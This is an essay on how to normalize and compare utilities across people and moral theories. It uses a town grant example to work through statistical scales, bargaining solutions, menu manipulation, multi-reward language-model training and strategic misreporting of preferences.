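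The calculation assumes we know nothing about which projects will be popular. If the town knew that the only close contest would be between the park and the library, equal influence would require giving everyone the same utility gap between those two. The result would be a majority vote, which the library would win two to one.

The benefits are also in units that the rule creates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the same scale to be used for choosing an option and for measuring how much each theory benefits. This consistency requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people benefit equally in any other sense. If a point on Ben's scale represents a tenth as much welfare as a point on Ana's, equal expected benefits in points still give him a tenth of her expected gain in welfare.

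### The probabilities behind an average

A mean or variance depends on how much weight we give each option. The calculations so far weight the three projects equally. If we give the pool a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, the standard deviations become 40.6 for Ana, 41.1 for Ben and 42.4 for Cleo. The park then beats the library by 3.88 to 3.69, although nobody's utilities have changed.

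Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities that person would assign to options before learning anything about the world. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also use a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each option takes up, so that splitting one option into two doesn't change the result. Neither group specifies what values the prior or the measure should take.

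It seems natural for one person who is uncertain about morality to use their own prior, but Ana, Ben and Cleo may have three different priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that every method of combining people's preferences has problems when people disagree about probabilities, so variance normalization is no worse than the others. But variance normalization needs a probability for each option, which range normalization doesn't. The town's residents could agree completely about what each project would do and still have no reason to assign the same probability to the pool as an option.

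### Armstrong's tests and prices

Stuart Armstrong worked on these scales with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but was less sure that one scale was best. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that they found no scale clearly superior to the others in every way.

One of his tests reverses the sign of someone's utilities. Suppose Ana's neighbour has the opposite preferences, with utilities of 0 for the park, 90 for the pool and 100 for the library. We might expect the two to cancel out. Under max-mean normalization, however, Ana's divisor is 63.3 and her neighbour's is 36.7. Their normalized utilities add up to 1.58 for the park and 2.73 for the library, so the neighbour prevails. Mean-min normalization has the opposite bias. Range, variance and mean-difference normalization all pass this test.

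Another test favours range normalization over variance and mean-difference normalization. Suppose a town will receive money for either a sports project or a music project, with equal chances, and must plan for both by choosing between two options for each. Ana cares only about which sports project is chosen and Ben only about which music project, and each scores their two options 0 and 100. There are four possible plans, and each resident's expected scores across them have a standard deviation of 25.

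Now suppose the town can also let its choice of sports project depend on whether it rains that day. The chance of rain is 50%, and nobody cares whether it rains. This makes eight plans in total. Ana's standard deviation falls to 17.7 while Ben's stays at 25, so her points count 41% more than his. Armstrong finds this worrying because we can always draw more distinctions that nobody cares about.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets most of the scales as prices. Paying utility means accepting a loss in some other part of life.

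| Scale | What the person is paying for | Ana's price | Ben's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | To choose the project themselves instead of letting an enemy choose | 100 | 100 |
| Max-mean | To choose the project themselves instead of having one picked at random | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| Mean-min | To have a project picked at random instead of letting an enemy choose | 36.7 | 51.7 |
| Mean difference | To get the better of two randomly picked projects instead of the worse (average price) | 66.7 | 66.7 |

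Each rule treats the amount a person would give up for something as equally large for everyone. Describing a rule this way makes its assumption easier to see, but it doesn't supply a common unit, because Ana gives up her own points and Ben gives up his. Armstrong could not fit variance normalization into this scheme because it squares utilities. The voting argument comes close to fitting it in, since Ana would give up as much as 0.61 points for a vote in the large town. But her vote is worth that much only on a particular scale, and the town is still trying to choose a scale.

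Armstrong liked max-mean best, even though it fails the sign test, because he saw the job of someone with a goal as moving the outcome from random to best. He later doubted the random starting point, partly because it includes options that nobody would choose. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he replaced it with the choice of a randomly selected dictator. This changes nothing in the grant example, because each project is one resident's favourite and so has a one in three chance either way.

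As he points out, the new rule can favour majorities twice, through their numbers and through the weight it gives each member. Suppose nine residents share Ana's preferences and one shares Ben's. A random dictator gives each of the nine an expected utility of 91, which is 9 below their maximum, and gives the tenth resident 10, which is 90 below his. Each of the nine therefore gets ten times the tenth resident's weight.

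### Equal variance in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use variance normalization to stop one goal from dominating the others. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies it to a system that makes a series of choices while uncertain between moral theories. Philosophers had not said which variance to equalize in that case, and the paper uses the variance among the available actions, averaged over time.

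Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) use variance normalization in *MO-GRPO* to train language models on several rewards at once. The standard method, GRPO, generates a group of responses, adds up each response's rewards and compares the total with the group's average. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

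In one test, a Llama model learned to translate English into Japanese using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. When the two rewards were scaled to have equal variances, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred the translations from equal-variance training to the untrained model's 69% of the time, while it preferred GRPO's to the untrained model's 36% of the time.

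*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scales new rewards using a running mean and standard deviation kept for each group of users with similar preferences.

Ichihara and colleagues had a separate measure of translation quality, so they could check whether equal variances improved it. The town has no such measure of whether its choice treats Ana, Ben and Cleo properly. Equal variances also don't give people equal influence when their preferences are correlated. After variance normalization, the town's totals have a correlation of 0.95 with Cleo's utilities, 0.35 with Ana's and −0.79 with Ben's, so the ranking closely follows Cleo's preferences and mostly opposes Ben's.

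### Equal say for people

For moral theories, the main argument for equal say is that it prevents fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we compare this theory with utilitarianism by assuming that a life has the same value in both, it can determine nearly every decision about lying even when we are 99.9999% sure that it is false.

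Fairness is another reason to give people equal say. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If one resident had vastly stronger preferences than everyone else, the others could reasonably object to letting that resident decide everything.

But we also have more reason to believe that people's stakes differ. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that can't be compared, and they argue that it doesn't show the true comparison between theories that can be. One of their examples is Meursault, who gradually stops valuing art, then other people and finally his own happiness. On a statistical scale, whatever he still values becomes more important at each step, until he values nothing and his weight suddenly drops to zero. Ana would likewise keep her full weight while she slowly lost interest in all the town's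 projects.

Variance normalization therefore does little to help people in greater need. Under range normalization, the clinic that Joan badly needs tied with the playground that Karl mildly prefers. With equal variances, the clinic wins by 2.35 to 2.12, but only because Joan also puts some value on a bus route, which brings her second choice closer to the middle of her scale. With only two options, every statistical scale amounts to majority voting, as range normalization does.

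Hausman argues that preference theorists can compare people only by the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this claim, pointing to other scales. But those scales can conflict with Hausman's premise that everyone at the bottom of their own ranking is equally badly off. If we set everyone's mean at 0 and standard deviation at 1, Ana's worst project scores −0.82 and Ben's scores −1.26. Someone who treats these scores as levels of welfare has to explain why Ben is worse off than Ana when each gets their worst project, and can't answer that his preferences are less satisfied. This problem doesn't arise if we use the scale only to give people an equal say.

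Unlike theories, people can also misreport their preferences or refuse to cooperate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how agents with different values could divide the gains from cooperating, requires a bargain to leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without it. Variance normalization doesn't guarantee this. If the town had already agreed to build the pool, switching to the library would lower Ana's utility from 10 to 0 and Ben's from 100 to 55, so both would have reason to reject it.

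## Equal gains and other scales measured from a baseline

The statistical scales compare a person's options with one another, but not with what that person would have if the town did nothing. Bargaining theorists measure each person's gains from a baseline, such as the status quo, and look for an outcome that leaves nobody below it.

Equal-gains scaling counts each person's gain from the baseline as equal in size to everyone else's. The gain can be the largest one each person could get or the one each person actually gets, and the result depends heavily on which we use. Suppose the baseline is building nothing, which scores 0 for Ana, Ben and Cleo. If we count each resident's largest possible gain as 1 and add up the scores, we get range normalization again, which chooses the park and leaves Ben with nothing. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* treats this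 kind of sum as a bargaining rule. If we instead want the residents' actual gains to be equal, the town has to draw lots, because every project leaves someone at 0.

### Three bargaining rules

Let *d*ᵢ be person *i*'s utility at the baseline, and let *m*ᵢ be the highest utility that person could have without pushing anyone else below the baseline.

- The egalitarian rule makes *u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ the same for everyone, and as large as possible. Proportional rules do the same for (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ, where the numbers *p*ᵢ are fixed in advance.
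- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) the same for everyone, and as large as possible. Each person gets the same share of their largest possible gain.
- The Nash rule maximizes the Nash product, (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

In the grant example, everyone's largest possible gain is 100 points, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose the same lottery. The table shows each project's probability and each resident's expected gain in points.

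| | Park | Pool | Library | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 46% | 13% | 41% | 47 | 36 | 68 |
| Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 44% | 36% | 21% | 47 | 47 | 47 |

The Nash rule differs mainly in moving probability from the pool to the library. The pool is Ben's favourite but is worth little or nothing to the others. The library is Cleo's favourite and still gives Ben 55. Compared with equal gains, the Nash lottery raises Cleo's gain by 45%, lowers Ben's by 24% and leaves Ana's almost unchanged. The product of the gains rises from about 104,000 to 115,000. The other two rules don't allow this change because it leaves Ben with less than his neighbours.

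Both results depend on the town's willingness to draw lots. Without lotteries, the Nash product is 0 for all three projects, so they tie. A lottery also differs from a real compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a donor who wants to split a budget between reducing poverty and helping animals. If the value of each cause rises in a straight line with spending, the Nash rule ranks splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally. They doubt that most people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

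### Why the Nash product needs no prior scale

As with products of pleasures, tripling Ben's numbers triples every Nash product and leaves their order unchanged. Adding a constant to his numbers changes nothing either, because it raises his baseline by the same amount. The Nash rule therefore works with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as they come. (Caradonna and Raines reach the same product by treating a proportional change in probabilities as a common unit.)

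John Nash proved in 1950 that, for two people, only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes no available gains, treats people alike when their positions are alike, ignores changes of zero and unit, and keeps its choice when options it didn't choose disappear and the baseline stays the same. The proof also works for three people, and the grant example shows how:

1. Divide each resident's utilities by that resident's gain under the Nash lottery, so that everyone's gain from the lottery is 1. The park now scores 100/47.2 for Ana and 60/68.2 for Cleo, which add up to 3. The pool and the library also total 3.
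2. Imagine a larger set of options containing every way of dividing a total of 3 between the residents. Their positions in this set are identical, so a rule that treats them alike and wastes nothing must give each of them 1.
3. Remove the divisions that the town can't actually provide. The outcome that gives everyone 1 is still available, so the rule must still choose it.
4. Return to the original scales. By the condition on zeros and units, the choice stays the same.

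The first step also shows that everyone gets at least a third of their largest possible gain. No project totals more than 3 on the new scale, so nobody's favourite project can be worth more to them than three times what they receive.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, used the same rescaling to test a bargain. He accepted an outcome only if a single set of weights makes it both efficient, meaning it has the highest weighted total, and equitable. Aumann describes Nash's solution as an instance of Shapley's method. In the grant example, the weights are 1 for Ana, 1.315 for Ben and 0.692 for Cleo. With these weights, each resident's weighted gain from the Nash lottery is about 47.2, and no project or lottery has a weighted total above 141.5. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who both used these weights could therefore agree on the lottery.

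The equal-gains lottery fails this test. Its gains are equal when all the weights are 1, but with those weights the park has a higher total, 160 against the lottery's 141.

Shapley's weights come from the chosen lottery, not from a measure of how much Ben's points are worth. Ben's weight is high because the lottery gives him few points, and Cleo's is low because it gives her many. We have to find the lottery before we can calculate the weights, so they can't give Ben an independent reason to accept the lottery.

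### Sacrifices and larger groups

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's condition on disappearing options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, they objected that the condition makes the rule ignore how much each side gives up to compromise.

Suppose two people with a baseline of 0 can choose between options worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery between them. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). If an option worth (100, 70) is added, the second person can have at least as much as before, whatever the first person gets. But the Nash rule switches to the new option, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second person drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives the new option a 77% chance and (0, 100) a 23% chance, so both people get an expected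 77. For two people, this rule guarantees that an expansion of the options in someone's favour never leaves them worse off.

Equal shares can be absurd in a larger group. Suppose a fourth resident, Dev, likes all three projects equally and thinks that building nothing is worse. He gets his largest possible gain from any project, while no lottery can give Ana, Ben and Cleo each more than 47% of theirs. The only way to give all four the same share is to build nothing. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) modifies the rule so that it raises the smallest share as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The town can then keep its lottery, and Dev gets his full gain.

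### What equal gains requires

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, divides bargaining rules by whether the size of a utility number represents something real, such as willingness to pay. It does under the egalitarian rule and the plain sum, but not under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

In the grant example, the egalitarian rule gave the same answer as Kalai–Smorodinsky only because all the scales ran from 0 to 100. If we triple Ben's numbers, the egalitarian rule chooses the park with probability 66%, the pool with 7% and the library with 27%. Ben's expected gain, measured on his original scale, falls from 47 to 22. Larger numbers give a person less influence under this rule because a small improvement already counts as a large gain, whereas they give a person more influence when we add up utilities.

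This matters even if the numbers are correct. Joan's clinic was worth 200 to her and Karl's playground 20 to him, on a scale we assumed was common to both. With a baseline of 0, the egalitarian rule gives the clinic a 9% chance and the playground a 91% chance, so that each person has an expected gain of about 18 points. The rule equalizes gains regardless of how badly off each person was to begin with. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give each project a 50% chance, and would still do so if Joan's need were ten times greater.

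The egalitarian rule has an advantage when people bargain in stages. Suppose the two people in the earlier example settle on (75, 75), then use it as the baseline when the (100, 70) option appears. Under the egalitarian rule they end up with 77 each, the same as if all the options had been there from the start. Under the Nash rule they end up with about 79 and 76, whereas bargaining in one stage would have given them 100 and 70. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proves that a rule must equalize gains on *some* scale if it meets a condition on sequences of bargains and three other conditions. The theorem doesn't identify a scale on which one person's gain really is as large as another's.

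### Choosing the baseline

The status quo can differ from what happens if people fail to agree. Suppose the town has provisionally approved the pool but will lose its grant unless all the residents agree on a plan. If the status quo is the baseline, Ben starts at 100 and any change would hurt him, so all three rules keep the pool. If the baseline is what happens without an agreement, everyone starts at 0 and the town holds one of the lotteries in the table.

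We could also use a randomly picked project as the baseline, which gives Ana 36.7, Ben 51.7 and Cleo 53.3. No lottery between the projects improves on this for one resident without hurting another, so the bargaining rules give each project a one in three chance. Max-mean normalization uses the random project only to set the scale. It counts each resident's largest gain from that baseline as 1 and adds up the scores, which leads it to choose the library. When scores are added, large gains for some people can outweigh losses that take others below the baseline.

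Armstrong's baseline, the choice of a random dictator, gives the same figures here. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this baseline isn't well defined if someone has several favourites. If Dev is chosen as dictator, for example, we don't know which of his favourite projects he would pick, and the others care which one it is.

Armstrong's method can choose an option that is everyone's second choice, even though the random dictator it uses as a baseline never would. In a comment on *best utility normalisation method to date*, he considers people who each score their own favourite 1, a shared second choice 1/2 and everything else 0. With ten people, the baseline is worth 0.1 to each of them, so they all have the same weight. The shared second choice then wins with a total of 5, against 1 for each favourite.

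Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to reach an agreement, because the theories bargain only metaphorically. They suggest choosing whatever baseline gives sensible results. There often is such a fact when people bargain, but it may be a bad guide to what anyone deserves.

Suppose building nothing would leave Ana at −50, perhaps because she is ill and has nowhere else to exercise. The other two stay at 0, and nobody's utilities for the projects change. The table shows each resident's expected utility, not the gain from the baseline.

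| | Ana, Ben, Cleo if Ana's fallback is 0 | Ana, Ben, Cleo if Ana's fallback is −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 47, 36, 68 | 14, 49, 92 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 47, 47, 47 | 32, 55, 55 |
| Egalitarian | 47, 47, 47 | 14, 64, 64 |

All three rules count Ana's rise from −50 as part of her gain, so they give her less of what she wants from the projects. The Nash rule cuts the park's probability from 46% to 14%.

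### Bargaining strength and moral claims

Ana's greater need for an agreement seems a poor reason to give her a worse one. An unrestricted baseline can produce the principle that Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. For example, if Ben could lower Ana's fallback to −50 by threatening to block her path to the river, he would get a larger share under all three rules without having to carry out the threat.

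The philosopher David Gauthier defended bargaining as a basis for morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought self-interested people have reason to accept and keep moral rules if they gain from everyone's cooperation. On this view, a fair agreement has to start from what people would have without it, because someone who would do better alone has no reason to join.

That explains why nobody should end up below the baseline, but not why Ana should get 32 instead of 47. The original equal-gains lottery would still leave Ben and Cleo 47 points above their fallback. Gauthier compares people's relative concessions, meaning the share of their largest possible gain that each gives up, and would minimize the largest one. Under the original lottery, Ana would now give up 35% of her largest possible gain, while Ben and Cleo would each give up 53% and could complain that they were conceding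 more. In the town's case, minimizing the largest relative concession gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky result.

Gauthier also restricts the baseline. His version of John Locke's proviso forbids people to better their position by worsening someone else's. This rules out Ben's threat and returns Ana's fallback to 0. But the proviso doesn't help her if the −50 comes from illness, since nobody took advantage of her. Critics make a similar objection on behalf of severely disabled people and animals, who may be unable to offer others enough to be included in the agreement.

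The proviso also creates a problem for Gauthier's project. He wanted to derive morality from rational agreement, but if the ban on taking advantage of others is already a moral rule, less of morality comes from the agreement. He can reply that people won't keep a bargain they made under threat once the threat is gone. This is a practical reason to exclude threats, but a weaker one where the threat never goes away. It also gives Ben and Cleo no reason to make up for Ana's illness.

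## How the set of options changes the scale

Suppose a councillor adds a waste depot to the list of projects. It scores −100 for Ana, who would live next to it, and 0 for Ben and Cleo. Nobody would choose the depot, because Ana and Cleo prefer the park and Ben thinks the two are equally bad. But Ana's worst option is now 100 points worse, which changes her range-normalized scores.

| | Park | Pool | Library | Depot |
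|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.55 | 2.05 | 0.00 |

Without the depot, the park beat the library by 1.60 to 1.55. With it, the library wins, because Ana's range doubles and each of her points counts half as much. Her preference for the park over the library shrinks from 1.00 to 0.50, while Ben and Cleo's combined preference for the library is still 0.95.

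A much milder option would have had the same effect, since any option that Ana rates more than about 5.3 points below the library is enough, as long as it doesn't also widen Ben's or Cleo's range. Adding the depot also changes the choice from the park to the library under mean-min, median-deviation and mean-difference normalization. Under max-mean and variance normalization, the library was already the choice.

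This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people's ranges really are equal. On that view, 100 of Ana's points were worth 100 of Ben's before the councillor listed the depot, but it takes 200 of hers to match 100 of his afterwards. These can't both be true, since listing a depot doesn't change how much anyone would enjoy a pool. Someone who only wants to give the residents an equal say avoids this contradiction. But Ana can still complain that her say in choosing between the three serious projects has halved because of a fourth that nobody wants.

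### Choosing the menu to get a result

An official who controls the list of options can use this to pick the winner. Adding the depot makes the library win. Adding an option worth −200 to both Ana and Cleo and 0 to Ben makes the pool win, by 2.37 to 2.22. The official adds something terrible for the people on the other side, which widens the range of their utilities, so their preference between the library and the pool counts for less after scaling.

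Removing an option can also change the winner. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives an example in which 15 voters score three candidates from 0 to 2. Seven voters give A 2 points, four give B 2 points, and four give C 2 points and B 1 point. All other scores are 0. A wins with 14 points, against 12 for B and 8 for C. If C withdraws, range normalization raises the last four voters' scores for B from 1 to 2, and B beats A by 16 to 14.

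Menton proves that finding the right candidates to add or remove is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty gives a town council little protection, because an official with ten possible extra projects has only 1,024 menus to try.

If we add up the voters' scores without rescaling them, a new candidate can't help an existing one to win. But Menton points out that voters who want as much influence as possible will give their favourite the highest score and their least favourite the lowest. If they do this each time the list of candidates changes, they are normalizing their own ballots, and a new candidate can again help an existing one to win.

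### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Such additions violate a principle that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler and Schlag divide it into two requirements. The first, which keeps the old name, is that the ranking of the options on the menu must not depend on what people think of options that aren't on it. The second, menu independence, is that removing options from the menu must not change the ranking of those that remain. Together they imply Arrow's condition on pairs. Menu independence lets us rank the park and the library as if they were the whole menu, and by the first requirement, their ranking then can't depend on what people think of the pool.

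If we scale each person's utilities over the current menu, we meet the first requirement but violate menu independence, as the depot shows. If we scale them over every *possible* option, we satisfy menu independence but violate the first requirement. The depot then affects Ana's scale whether or not anyone proposes it, so adding it to the menu doesn't change her scale. But Ana could change the ranking of the three projects just by changing her mind about the depot.

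Peitler and Schlag prove that we get one or the other of these versions of relative utilitarianism if we relax one requirement and keep the other in full, along with conditions such as strong Pareto and anonymity. The relaxed requirement still applies to any option that each person considers as good as some lottery over the remaining options. It doesn't apply to the depot, because Ana considers it worse than any lottery over the three projects. For three people, the proofs need at least ten possible options.

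Dhillon and Mertens deliberately give up part of Arrow's condition for the reason given in their opening quotation: we can't compare the strength of two people's preferences between *x* and *y* without looking at other options too. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, goes further and thinks Arrow should never have imposed the condition. He blames Arrow's choice on an unreflective use of logical positivism, which treats untestable claims as meaningless.

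These are good reasons to look beyond the park and the library when comparing them, but they don't show that the other options should be whatever happens to be on today's menu. Peitler and Schlag defend using the menu with an example from Sen, in which a guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. The second apple matters because it makes taking an apple polite. The depot doesn't change what it would mean to build the park, so the example gives us no reason to let the depot affect the result.

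### One menu or all menus

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss this choice in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, using two terms from Sen. Narrow normalization rescales everyone's utilities for each decision, using only the options available in that decision. Broad normalization uses a single scale for all the decisions that might arise.

Narrow normalization can produce cycles, because every statistical scale amounts to majority voting when there are only two options. In the grant example, the park beats the pool, the pool beats the library, and the library beats the park. An official who chooses the order of the comparisons can therefore make any of the three win. To get the library, the official compares the park with the pool first, and then the park with the library. To get the pool, the official starts with the park and the library.

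Broad normalization prevents this. If the broad scale gives each resident a range of 100 points, the totals are 1.60 for the park, 1.55 for the library and 1.10 for the pool, whichever two the town is comparing. Broad normalization also gives residents more influence over decisions that matter more to them. A resident's slight preference for green litter bins over grey ones would count for very little on a broad scale, whereas narrow normalization gives that resident as much influence over the bins as over the grant.

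To calculate a broad scale, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues average each person's range or variance over all possible menus, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the town will choose among the original three projects, with a 10% chance that the depot is also on the menu. Ana's average range is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 points. The library beats the park by 1.55 to 1.51 if the depot is not on the menu, and by the same margin of 0.04 if it is. If the depot's chance is only 5%, Ana's average range is 105 and the park wins by 0.002. The winner changes at a chance of about 5.3%.

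The official can no longer gain by adding the depot at the last minute, but can gain by persuading people that the depot was always fairly likely. A real town would need probabilities for every set of options it might have faced, and few people could state them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their method is hard to use, but reply that it describes what makes a choice correct, not how to find it. That reply is fair in moral philosophy, but it doesn't help a council that has to show Ana how it calculated her weight.

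Using every conceivable option instead would avoid these probabilities, but then some people may have no best or worst option. Peitler and Schlag object to a theory that lets the planner choose which options are relevant, arguing that the planner could justify nearly any decision by picking the right set.

### Sequences of choices that leave everyone worse off

Narrow normalization can also produce a series of decisions that everyone has reason to regret. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows this for moral theories. Suppose someone is 50% confident in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise their confidence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a bold action and a safe one. The bold action is worth 5 according to the theory the paper supports and 1 according to the other, while the safe action is worth 4 according to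 both.

With only two actions available, range and variance normalization both select the action that ranks higher on the more credible theory, so this person will take the bold action whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it. According to that theory, the plan therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, less than the 4 from always playing safe. The same is true of the second theory. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated case in which the values at stake don't depend on which theory the paper supports. With the same change in confidence, the recommended plan in that case has an expected value of 5.3 according to both theories, while an available alternative has 6.

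The same thing can happen to people. Suppose the town votes on one measure a year for three years. The table shows how each measure would change each resident's utility, measured on that resident's own scale.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Year 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Year 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under narrow normalization, every measure passes by two votes to one, and each resident ends up worse off by their own standards. We can see that this result is bad without comparing anyone's utilities.

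Fixed weights, even arbitrary ones, would prevent the town from passing all three measures. Together the measures leave every resident one point worse off, so their combined weighted total is negative under any positive weights. At least one measure must therefore have a negative total, and the town would reject it. Gustafsson similarly concludes that a fixed exchange rate between moral theories avoids the problem, even if we can't justify the rate.

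Another solution is to normalize over whole plans instead of single decisions. The town would then reject all three measures. Gustafsson objects that the right choice in year 3 would depend on options from years 1 and 2 that are no longer available. He also finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now could depend on the probabilities they started with, as it does under the broad version of variance normalization. Both objections are about where the weights come from. A broad scale still avoids the bad sequences, because it keeps the weights fixed.

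### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

Broad and narrow scales can both depend on how finely we divide the options. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* tests this in two ways. The first adds a duplicate, an option everyone considers exactly as good as an existing one. The second lets the choice depend on something nobody cares about, like the rain in the example of the sports and music projects.

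| Scale | Unaffected by duplicates? | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | Yes |
| Mean difference | No | No |
| Variance | No | No |

Adding a duplicate option leaves everyone's best and worst scores unchanged, but it shifts the averages that the other scales depend on. For example, if an architect submits two designs for the pool and each resident rates the two equally, variance normalization switches from the library to the park, just as it did when the pool had a probability of 50%.

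Gustafsson points out that giving each option a probability, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose, doesn't deal with true duplicates. A second design is a new option with its own probability, so the two designs together have more weight than the first had alone.

Range normalization passes the other test because the best plan takes the best option in every situation, and the worst plan takes the worst. Splitting a situation into rainy and dry versions doesn't change either plan's expected utility. But it creates plans that do one thing in the rain and another in the dry, and their middling results reduce the variance across plans for anyone who cares about that choice.

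Despite these advantages, the depot can still change the scale under range normalization, because it is neither a duplicate nor an irrelevant distinction. Armstrong notes that none of these scales satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Variance also has a practical advantage when there are too many options to list. A comment on Armstrong's post suggests that we can estimate variance from a random sample, whereas a sample may miss the best and worst options, which determine the range.

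### Leaving out dominated options

In 1951, Arrow called it "extremely unsatisfactory" that an option nobody would choose can affect the result of the zero-one rule. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, remove this problem by setting each person's scale from 0 to 1 over only the undominated options. An option is dominated if some other option, or a lottery between others, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Gonczarowski and Segev then average everyone's scores and define an option's inefficiency as the gap between its average and the highest average available.

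The park dominates the depot, so Ana's scale still runs from 0 to 100. The park has an inefficiency of 0, the library 0.017, the pool 0.167 and the depot 0.867. If the town chooses the library instead of the park, for example, residents lose an average of 1.7% of their ranges. The town doesn't have to imagine the worst thing that could happen to each resident, because dominated options don't affect the scales.

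Gonczarowski and Segev prove that only this measure meets their six axioms, apart from the choice of unit. One axiom is a weaker form of independence, which applies only if removing options leaves each person's best option, and their worst undominated option, as good as before. The axioms also make the numbers comparable between decisions. This lets them study a common way of allocating things like school places, in which people take turns to choose in a random order. They show that no other method that uses only people's rankings and gives them no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%.

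The official can still influence the result by adding an option that isn't dominated. Suppose the new option is a marina worth 150 to Ana and 0 to Ben and Cleo. It is Ana's favourite, so nothing dominates it. The marina can't win, but it lowers her score for the park from 1.00 to 0.67, and the library then beats the park by 1.55 to 1.27. The measure also reduces to a majority vote when there are two options and neither dominates the other. It therefore produces the same cycle between the park, the pool and the library, and all three of the proposals that together leave every resident worse off would pass.

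## What people gain by misreporting their preferences

Residents can influence the result by misstating what they want. If the town adds up whatever numbers people submit, residents can gain by inflating theirs. Ben can multiply his figures by 10, which gives the pool 1,010 points, the library 650 and the park 160. Cleo can then multiply hers by 100, and each can keep raising their numbers in response to the other. In Aziz's example of people dividing a set of items, whoever reports the highest utility for every item gets them all. If the town instead tries to raise the lowest utility, people gain by reporting smaller numbers.

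Once utilities are normalized, people gain nothing by multiplying all their figures by 10. But they can still lie about how their options compare with one another.

### A profitable lie on each scale

In each row of the table, one resident lies and the other two are honest.

| Scale | Honest totals | Lie | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Park 1.60, library 1.55 | Ben reports the library as 100 instead of 55 | Library 2.00, park 1.60 |
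| Mean-min | Park 3.85, library 2.94 | Ben reports the pool as 0 instead of 100 | Library 4.88, park 3.85 |
| Max-mean | Library 3.28, park 2.86 | Ana reports the pool as 60 instead of 10 | Park 3.43, library 3.28 |
| Variance | Library 3.78, park 3.68 | Ana reports the pool as 50 instead of 10 | Park 3.91, library 3.78 |
| Noticeable differences | Library 36, park 35 | Ana answers as if she noticed gaps of 4 points instead of 5 | Park 40, library 36 |

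Ben gains 55 points by misreporting his preferences, and Ana gains 100 by misreporting hers. Under mean-min normalization, Ben has to report that he doesn't like his favourite, because lowering his average gives his other scores more weight.

Ana's lie about the pool works because variance normalization divides her reported utilities by their standard deviation. Reporting 50 for the pool, her second choice, moves it to the middle of her scale and lowers her standard deviation from 45.0 to 40.8, so her preference for the park over the library counts 10% more. But if she had reported 60, the pool would have won by 3.91 to 3.89, and she would have gained only 10 points.

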